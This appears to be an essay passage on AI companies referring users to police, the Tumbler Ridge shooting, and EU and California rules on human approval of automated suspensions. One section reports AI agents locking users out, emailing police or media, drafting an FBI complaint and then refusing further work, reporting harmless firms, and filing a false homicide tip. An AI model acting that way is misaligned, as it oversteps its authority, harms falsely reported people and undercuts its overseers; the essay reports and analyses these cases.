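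In Tennessee, the school could have looked into the context but had a legal reason not to wait. In Baltimore County, reviewers stopped the response, but the principal restarted it without them.

Adding another reviewer would not have solved most of these problems. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of mistakes, only 0.8% get past all of them. But if two of them assume the third has checked properly, 20% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

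A reviewer can protect people only if she can see the evidence behind the signal and reject the signal without fearing for her job. Her decision also has to bind everyone who acts later, including people who receive the original alert by another route.

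## AI services that report their users to the police

Companies that run AI chatbots also search private messages for signs of violence, and they monitor far more people than any school district does. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a rival called Claude. Both companies ban users who seem to be planning an attack, and they report some of them to the police without waiting for a request.

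### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its procedure in a post, *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Software first searches what users write and do, partly with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as threats. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

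If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. It does not report most bans for violence to the police. Staff investigate a small number of cases further and rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The company therefore sets a higher threshold for referring a user to the police than for banning one. This is right under the cost rule, because a referral can lead to a search or detention. An appeal can also reverse a ban but not a police visit.

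Less is public about Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes an arrest report that sets out a similar process. Software monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content and passes the more severe ones to human reviewers, who decide whether to tell the police. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, includes a spokesperson's statement about a San Francisco user who threatened the company's chief executive. The spokesperson said that Anthropic had banned the account, "consistent with our standard practice", and referred the case. Anthropic also tracks some users over time through what it calls a "person-of-interest process".

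Anthropic's privacy policy sets a lower bar than OpenAI's standard. It allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent, and a threat to property alone is enough. A separate policy on government requests for data is narrower and covers emergencies that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Both policies describe when Anthropic may disclose data, not when it will. The company has not publicly explained the criteria behind its best-known referral, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

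### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert local authorities, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. The leaders decided against it and closed the account.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. Dupré adds that the company's customer service had been found encouraging banned users to open new accounts.

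On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then five pupils and an education assistant at the town's secondary school. OpenAI found the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa. Two days later, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria if it discovered it today.

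British Columbia's government gives a different account in a lawsuit. It alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the leaders applied a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. Both accounts could be true, because the old standard required a risk to be credible and imminent, and the reviewers may have thought it only credible.

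Banning a user without telling the police works badly when the user's threat is credible but not yet imminent. The company can no longer see whether the danger is growing, unless it recognises the user's next account. The police, who might have been able to check for weapons or talk to the family, never learn about the banned account.

### What changed in the criteria

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes OpenAI's earlier standard as "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The April 2026 post still requires an imminent and credible risk but refers only to "harm". OpenAI has not said whether it dropped "serious physical" deliberately.

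The main change is that OpenAI's criteria now recognise that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Someone who describes a gun and a wish to kill, but names no school or day, can therefore meet the criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts also help the company assess difficult cases.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who come back, and periodically assess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

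O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the work may have begun before the shooting, which would be awkward for the company. Her letter mentions no search through accounts already banned under the old criteria. A lower threshold doesn't protect people from a user whose case is closed unless someone reviews that case again.

The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account is also hard to test, because everyone involved knows what its owner did. A fairer test would mix the old conversations with those of other banned users and give them to reviewers who didn't know which was which. If the reviewers decided to refer this account but also half of the others, the new criteria would be less impressive than the letter suggests.

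### Lawsuits and a bill

By late April 2026, families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia sued in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. By then there were 37 other American lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. The province names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and wants the company to help pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. It also demands the shooter's chat logs and changes to ChatGPT.

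The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy." This is possible but not certain. A call in June 2025 might have led officers to a weapon, or to a frightened teenager who denied everything and then waited eight months. No court has ruled on the claim.

Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Tom's Hardware notes that the privacy policy for Canadian users allowed the company to share data with the authorities but did not oblige it to. The lawsuits are partly an attempt to establish such an obligation. Even if they fail, they may lower the referral threshold, because a company that misses an attacker faces dozens of claims and a user who gets an unnecessary police visit will rarely sue.

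The Canadian government has chosen to regulate more broadly. Shortly before it introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, Western Standard's *Ottawa moving to ban social media for children under 16* reported that the bill would include protocols for AI companies to report credible threats of violence to the police. Accounts of the bill as introduced are vaguer. *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026) describes a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly, including crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol could mean calling the police or showing the user a helpline number.

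A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. Officials expect that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*. On that timetable, the commission would start work around the end of 2028. Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia welcomed the bill but considers it short of what the province wanted. The province's attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code so prosecutors can hold AI companies to account.

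### From 30 a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI employees had argued before the shooting about when to call the police. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint, staff met in the summer of 2025 to settle the question by reviewing about ten cases. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, but its lawyers wanted more privacy for users, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed internally.

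In one of the cases, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. In another, a teenager in Texas role-played shooting his classmates for hours at a time and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and as far as employees know he has not hurt anyone. That doesn't show the decision was right, because even if the chance of an attack had been one in ten, there would most likely have been none.

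On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. That is a rate of more than 800 a year, or at least 27 times the earlier figure. Referrals almost certainly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier figure came from a newspaper's unnamed sources, while the later one is the company's own count for a single quarter. OpenAI has not defined a referral, so one user whose case goes to two agencies might count once or twice. Growth in users or improvements in the software may also have added referrals without any change in the criteria.

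Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omitted the countries, the kinds of threat, the arrests and charges, and the number of conversations behind the total. Without outcomes, the count can't show how accurate the referrals were, because it would be the same whether 150 of the 200 people had been about to attack someone or only two had. It also doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI's staff reviewed but didn't report.

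OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. In one, it passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Those dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so his referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

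OpenAI has published counts of government requests for user data for longer than it has published counts of its own reports to police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. The company now volunteers reports about violence many times more often than governments make emergency requests. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including outcomes.

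The same announcement added steps milder than a ban. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. The pause is a form of enforced rest that lets the company act on a user who worries a reviewer but hasn't done enough to be banned. Unlike a ban, it leaves the user with an account that the company can still see.

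### What the police found

A handful of referrals have become public in enough detail to compare. The table combines accounts by Tom's Hardware, Freedom Bunker and Rijo.

| Chat | What the user allegedly wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Florida, March 2026 | He spoke about killing his ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea to charges including written threats to kill, eight years' probation |
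| ChatGPT, Brazil, over two months | He planned to kill his son and attack police | 54 days in detention, then release under restrictions |
| Claude, San Francisco, 14 August 2026 | He had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Claude, Florida, 26 September 2026 | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| Claude, South Korea, 24 November 2026 | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | A search that found no explosives and no danger |

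These five cases are weak evidence about other referrals. Newspapers seldom report referrals that police drop, so the publicly known cases probably overstate how often officers find something worth acting on.

A woman in Florida told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. A reviewer at Anthropic judged her message a credible threat and reported it, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she denied any intention of attacking. However, she allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day, which a careful reviewer would have to take seriously.

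Florida's law covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat in a private paper diary would probably not qualify, but one in a chat with Claude might, because Anthropic's staff may read it. The review that brought her words to the sheriff may therefore also have helped to make them a crime. Whether the court accepts this reading matters to anyone who writes angry messages to a chatbot.

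A man in his 40s in South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would ship explosives there. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI. The FBI passed them to the South Korean police, who traced him through his internet address. On 2 December officers searched his flat in Namyangju, near Seoul, while a tactical unit stood by. He told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), the police decided there was no danger and closed the investigation on the spot, but were still considering whether he could face charges.

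He was a false positive by the police's own judgement. The referral may still have been reasonable, since nobody reading those sentences in California could know that the writer was an irritated man across the Pacific with no explosives. But Anthropic could have estimated how likely he was to carry out the threat, and it had a stake in the answer because it was the target. In the San Francisco case, too, the company that assessed the threat was its target.

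The search took place eight days after the message. If the man had posted a bomb, it could have arrived by then. Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once, so most of the delay probably came from passing the report through two national agencies. OpenAI's promised contacts with Canadian police should reduce this kind of delay. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic itself caused the delay, because it told the police four days after the chat.

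### More reports or fewer

People who want more reporting point out that the company may be the only one who knows about a planned attack, because someone planning alone may tell a chatbot and nobody else. OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and approximate location, so a referral would have taken almost no effort. The police can combine a worrying chat with information the company can't see, such as a gun licence or a neighbour's call the month before.

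Lowering the threshold for reporting users can catch a few more attackers while sending police to many more harmless people. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and 300 of them are planning an attack. Under a strict standard, the software and reviewers together might refer 80% of the planners and one in 100,000 of everyone else, or 240 planners and about 3,000 harmless people. Under a looser standard, they might refer 90% of the planners and one in 20,000 of everyone else, or 270 planners and about 15,000 harmless people. The looser standard catches 30 more planners but leads to about 12,000 more police visits to harmless people.

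That could be worth it if each visit is a polite conversation on the doorstep, but it is much harder to defend if visits resemble the one in Baltimore County, where officers drew their guns on boys with a bag of crisps. In the dispute over its own referrals, OpenAI similarly warned of the distress that an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family.

Geist opposes lowering the threshold by law, partly because a duty to report worrying chats would presumably extend to almost everything people write, since technology companies also carry their emails and store their documents. He concedes that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than a ban alone. But he thinks a company should be held accountable for having a sound procedure and following it, and he objects that a Canadian minister had to summon executives to find out what the procedure was.

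Geist proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make to the police each year. If a standard then looks too strict, he wants the government to write a uniform one. Publishing first is better, because lawmakers setting a threshold today would have to guess. British Columbia may be right that OpenAI's old threshold was too high, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the new one is too low. To settle that, companies would have to publish not only yearly totals but also what the police tell them they found.

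Transparency alone would not have stopped the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and it doesn't help a reviewer who is looking at an alarming chat. The most useful change for that reviewer may be having options besides doing nothing and calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked accounts with a teenager if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April, the company was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact for times when they may need support. A parent who learned that a son had uploaded a map of his school could search his room that evening. Alerting a parent won't help if the parent is the intended victim or if the danger is immediate.

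### When the AI makes the report itself

In all these cases a person decided to contact the authorities. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, can contact them without a person making that decision.

Anthropic reported such behaviour in May 2025 in the system card, a safety document released with Claude Opus 4. Early versions locked users out of their computers or sent mass emails to the police or the media to report wrongdoing, according to Real.gr's *AI μοντέλο απείλησε τον μηχανικό ότι θα αποκαλύψει την κρυφή του σχέση*, a Greek article based on TechCrunch's coverage. In the tests, Anthropic's researchers strongly encouraged the model to act by placing it among users committing serious misconduct, giving it control of a computer, and telling it to take initiative.

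Soon afterwards, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly noted that such behaviour seemed to have appeared only in research, not in ordinary use. The greater concern it raises is that lawmakers may require models to inform the police once they know that models can. The victims of this "AI swatting", named after hoax calls that send armed police to someone's home, would mostly be researchers testing the safeguards and people who are merely curious about how a nuclear weapon works.

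Later tests suggest that models are poor judges of when to call the police. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent called Claudius run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. After ten days without a sale, Claudius decided to close the business, then noticed that someone was still charging it a $2 fee. It drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The email was never sent because the team controlled outgoing messages, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. When told to keep working, Claudius refused, saying the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

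In October 2025 Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another. Some models tried to report companies whose supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models seem to have reacted to signs of a scandal, such as secret memos and complicit bosses, without checking whether anyone was in danger.

Developers now tell their models to let people decide whether to report a user. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, a model should try to prevent imminent harm by giving warnings and encouraging the user to seek help, but should not contact anyone outside the conversation. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic accepts that this could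 sometimes mean staying silent about something terrible. It chose the rule because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement in such cases, mistakes could be serious, and society has no established way to handle reports from an AI.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully follow its written guidelines. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The tip looked as though it came from someone who might know about the case. Anthropic told the police that the model had been taking part in an automated test on randomly selected websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

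This failure differed from the one in the system card. The model seems to have come across a form and filled it in, as it might have done on a shopping site. Nothing in the police's account suggests that it had identified anything as a crime. A false tip would affect the person it described in the same way, whatever led the model to submit it.

The police website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. It ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. With Claudius, the people running the experiment had checked each message before it went out, which is a much better safeguard than relying on the recipient's spam filter.

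## Who must authorise an intervention

Like the AI agents just described, systems that limit what people may do differ in whether a person approves each action beforehand and who that person is.

### Four forms of authorisation

Under advance approval, someone approves a rule and the system then applies it on its own, as DiDi's app does at 13 hours. Under a veto, the system announces the intervention and goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. Under confirmation, the system doesn't intervene until a human agrees. Independent approval requires that agreement to come from someone who doesn't answer to whoever runs the system, such as a judge or an outside doctor.

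A veto and a confirmation can both appear on screen as an alert with two buttons, but they have different results when nobody responds. If a night supervisor receives 200 alerts and has time to look at only 50, a system with a veto still blocks the other 150 people, while a system that needs confirmation lets those 150 alerts lapse, including any that were right. The default should be the less harmful mistake, so a veto suits short blocks against serious dangers, and confirmation suits anything that would place a heavy burden on the person.

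| Form | Time it needs | Enforced rest | Removal from a role | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | None | An app takes a driver offline after 13 hours | An app closes an account when the driver's licence expires, until someone checks the new one | Only for minutes, such as a laboratory airlock during decontamination |
| Veto | Seconds to minutes | A mine's system takes a driver off the next load unless the supervisor objects | A system withdraws an operator's remote access to a crane unless the duty engineer objects | Unsuitable |
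| Confirmation | Minutes to days | A dispatcher stands a driver down after reading an analyst's report | A manager closes a courier's account after hearing his side | An officer arrests a man who is carrying a rifle towards a school |
| Independent approval | Hours to weeks | An outside doctor signs a surgeon off work for a month | A tribunal withdraws a doctor's licence | A judge extends a detention |

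The table shows what suits each form, which is not always what the law allows.

Waiting for a person is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let s be the share of wrongful interventions that the person would prevent, and W the harm that the delay does if the danger is real. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay and any dangerous people she lets off by mistake, the check is worth having when

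s × (1 − p) × C > p × W

Suppose a company is 70% sure that a courier is cheating, wrongly closing his account would cost him $2,000, and a human reviewer would catch half of such mistakes. Review would then prevent an average loss of $300. If the review takes two hours and a real cheat could take another $100 in that time, the delay costs $70 on average, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than $230. When a driver is asleep on a motorway, intervening by mistake would do little harm and waiting could do a great deal, so no review is worth the delay.

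Severe interventions call for a form of authorisation lower in the table, while urgent dangers call for one higher up. When a danger is urgent and the intervention severe, the usual solution is for someone with limited authority to approve a short intervention, which lapses unless someone with more authority extends it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on each decision, but this failed for most of Uber's decisions in Amsterdam. It can also try to divide the work, so that one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

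The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. But a lender that buys a score usually can't explain how the agency calculated it, so neither company would have had to account for the refusal.

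The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

The same reasoning could apply to safety scores. Suppose a vendor sells a fatigue score to haulage firms, and the firms suspend 98 of every 100 drivers it flags. The vendor is then probably making the decisions, even if a supervisor announces each suspension. The vendor probably isn't making them if the firms suspend only 40 of the 100 after talking to the drivers.

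How often supervisors agree with the score is an imperfect test, since they would also follow a very accurate score almost every time. A court could learn more from whether the supervisor had information the score lacked and whether she recorded her own reasons.

The judgment came eight months after the Amsterdam rulings and weakens the reading that Metikoš criticised. A driver may now have a stronger claim to an explanation when a person formally makes the decision but mostly follows a score. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so a platform that does its own scoring can still argue that its case is different.

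Under Article 22's exceptions, a company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The software can therefore act before any human reviews the case.

### A human being for every suspension

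The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) reverses that order for people who work through apps. Article 10(5) requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees.

In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for Europe's trade unions, Wray (2026) interprets Article 10(5) as a ban on fully automated decisions such as suspensions. On this reading, software may still recommend a suspension, but a person must at least confirm it. A platform's general duty to oversee its systems is looser. Wray reports that the European Commission's expert group calls it "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people monitor the system and step in where necessary. Software can therefore assign deliveries without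 a person approving each one, but it shouldn't on its own cut a courier off from all deliveries.

Under this requirement, if a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver smells of alcohol, the platform's software can't suspend him, even for an hour while someone looks into it. The platform needs an employee on duty to make that decision, which is easy for Uber but expensive for a small firm.

Article 10(2) requires the people who oversee these systems to have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. Uber Eats' reviewers in the Canberra case could consider only five matters, so they probably would not have had enough authority. The platform also may not dismiss or discipline people for overseeing its systems, which addresses the lack of independence that Hausman suspected in American immigration officers.

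However, the protection covers people whose function is "oversight and evaluation", and a platform could argue that an employee who only approves suspensions does neither. National laws could close this gap by protecting anyone who takes a decision under Article 10(5).

Article 11 also requires the platform to give the worker written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and to name a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

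A platform's deadline for correcting an infringement can pass before its deadline for answering a request for review. If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing his account, the platform has until day 24 to answer, but it should have corrected any infringement by day 14. A platform that waits for complaints before checking its decisions may therefore miss the correction deadline. Unlike Article 10(5), Article 11 excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, which has its own rules on complaints.

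### Does an hours lockout need a person?

Suppose a European ride-hailing company copied DiDi's eight-hour lockout. Whether a human would have to approve each one depends on what "restrict" means.

The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, suggest that an eight-hour lockout counts as restricting an account. By their definition, a platform restricts an account whenever it limits how far someone can use it to work, for instance by offering the person fewer jobs, and they set no minimum length. Arguing that the timer is simple wouldn't help the company much either, because Wray counts even basic working-time recorders as automated monitoring systems.

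The rule's purpose, however, suggests that it does not cover a night's enforced rest after 13 hours online. The definition appears in a recital about platforms that restrict an account instead of formally ending the relationship, which a night's rest hardly resembles. Another recital justifies requiring human decisions by their serious impact on workers, and the phrase "equivalent detriment" in Article 10(5) suggests that lawmakers had substantial losses in mind.

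Article 10(5) would have little effect if the company could argue that its managers took the decision when they adopted the limit, because managers adopt every fraud rule too. A stronger argument is that counting hours requires no judgement, whereas applying a fraud rule means inferring dishonesty from a pattern. But even a count of hours can require judgement, because a driver may have left the app open while he slept at home, and a person could find that out.

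The literal reading seems stronger, because Article 10(5) covers "any decision" to restrict an account. Courts have had almost no time to settle the point, so a cautious company would have staff confirm each lockout. If 500 drivers a day reached the limit and each case took a minute, confirming them would take just over eight hours of work a day. The two-week reply would come far too late for these drivers.

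Lawmakers could also set a legal limit on driving hours, as New York City has done. The company could then say it was applying the law, although Article 10(5) has no express exception for that. Even without such a limit, workers who win employee status with the directive's help will gain a right to rest under EU law, generally at least 11 hours in every 24, which is longer than DiDi's block.

Measuring tiredness directly might be even harder. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive bans platforms from processing data about a worker's psychological state or inferring the worker's state of health, whoever makes the decision. The recitals to the EU's AI Act treat a driver's fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, but the directive doesn't clarify this. A platform could therefore need a person to approve a simple timer and be barred from using a drowsiness camera at all.

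### Three countries or four

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) still listed three on 1 December and reported that about half of the other 24 were debating bills.

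After the deadline, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The Hungarian news site 444 names Lithuania as the fourth. The difference may come from when each count was made or what each source treats as a finished law.

Neither figure shows the partial progress some countries had made. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, according to 444. But eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

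On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. It can take governments that miss the deadline to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute was not surprised by the delay in countries with elections. She was more worried that Czechia might use the new law to weaken workers' protection in other sectors, although the platform work directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering existing standards.

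The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it, though judges should interpret existing law consistently with it where they can. If software closed a Berlin courier's account on 3 December, the courier would still depend mainly on the GDPR, with its exceptions. Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, had urged Germany to give such workers enforceable rights to explanations and human review, and safeguards against opaque deactivation.

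### The AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act covers many employers that are not platforms but doesn't require a human decision in each case. It treats AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to decide on dismissals or to monitor workers' performance and behaviour. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell workers before using the system on them.

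Someone must therefore be able to intervene, but the employer can let the system act without confirmation. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may lift this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

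From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the human can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on such a system and whom to contact. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

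A human could do this superficially, because the law allows her to corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. If a courier's rating were the reason, she could check that the 20 thumbs down exist without asking why customers gave them. The law is stronger on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This makes sense because the employer holds the records.

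The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a decision takes half an hour of a manager's time and costs $20, an employer facing only that penalty would save money on average by skipping the check, unless the chance of getting caught is above 4%. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which may worry employers more. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua.

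The law probably won't help most of the state's ride-hailing drivers. Legislators changed "worker" to "employee" in the bill and removed "deactivation" from the main duties, as the successive digests on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The part on proof still mentions deactivation, but most app drivers in California are contractors under a 2020 ballot measure. Before some of those changes, a California Assembly committee had already described the bill as a narrower version of one the governor vetoed in 2025.

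In California, a system could probably lawfully lock someone out after a set number of hours without a person's approval. The state's law covers systems derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, and a simple count of hours hardly fits that description. Enforced rest is also not clearly discipline. Under the European directive, the same lockout may need a human decision each time.

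### Legal authority to detain

No employer or AI company can authorise detention. An Anthropic employee could decide to send the South Korean user's messages to the FBI, but only the police could decide whether to detain him, and they needed their own legal basis.

In the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, that basis must satisfy Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lists the only grounds for taking away someone's liberty. They include conviction by a court, reasonable suspicion of a crime, preventing a crime, stopping the spread of an infectious disease, mental illness, and immigration control. A high risk score is not on the list, so it can only serve as evidence for one of these grounds.

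A score alone is weak evidence. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990) that reasonable suspicion requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer. A model's score that the officer can't explain would not meet that standard by itself, but the message the model scored might.

In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), the court held that states may detain someone to prevent a concrete and specific offence, but not as part of a general policy of detaining people they consider dangerous. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), it accepted that Danish police could hold three football supporters for more than seven hours to prevent a fight in Copenhagen that same day. It expected release within hours, once the risk had passed. A forecast that a man may attack somebody within a year would not identify the place, time or victims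 closely enough.

A doctor must usually examine a person before they are detained for mental illness, though in an emergency the examination can follow soon afterwards. Under *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), objective medical evidence must show that the person has a real disorder serious enough to require confinement, and the detention may last only as long as the disorder does.

For criminal suspects, the independent decision also comes after the arrest. The police must promptly tell anyone they detain why, and must bring suspects promptly before a judge. In *Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1988), four days and six hours without seeing a judge was too long, even in a terrorism case. Anyone detained can also ask a court to rule speedily on whether the detention is lawful and to order their release if it is not. People detained unlawfully have a right to compensation.

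This is the split decision described earlier, in which an officer confirms and a judge then approves. But if the software's owner withholds the evidence behind the alert as a trade secret, the judge can do little more than confirm that an alert existed.

### One careful rule or many hurried approvals

The European directive is based on the view that a person should decide each serious case. The main argument is that no rule can anticipate every relevant fact, such as why passengers keep cancelling on a driver who waits outside a railway station. A person can ask the driver, give reasons for the decision and answer for it. It also matters to someone who has lost his living that somebody considered his particular case, even if the outcome is the same.

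A less obvious argument for requiring human approval is that it takes time and money. A platform whose software can suspend 10,000 people at no expense may do so over trivial lapses. If someone must spend ten minutes reviewing each suspension, managers have a reason to ask which ones matter.

The opposing argument is that careful approval of the rule protects people better than hurried approval of each alert. If a platform gets 10,000 alerts a day and employs 20 reviewers who each read cases for seven hours, they have about 50 seconds per alert. Five experts working on the rule for six weeks could give it roughly 1,000 hours, in which they could test it on past cases, find out which groups it misjudges and let workers criticise it.

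A rule also treats similar cases the same way, and its results don't depend on whether an official is tired or afraid of a supervisor. Case-by-case decisions gave people little protection in ICE's New York office. A human signature can make matters worse if it persuades a court or the public that someone thought about the case when no one did.

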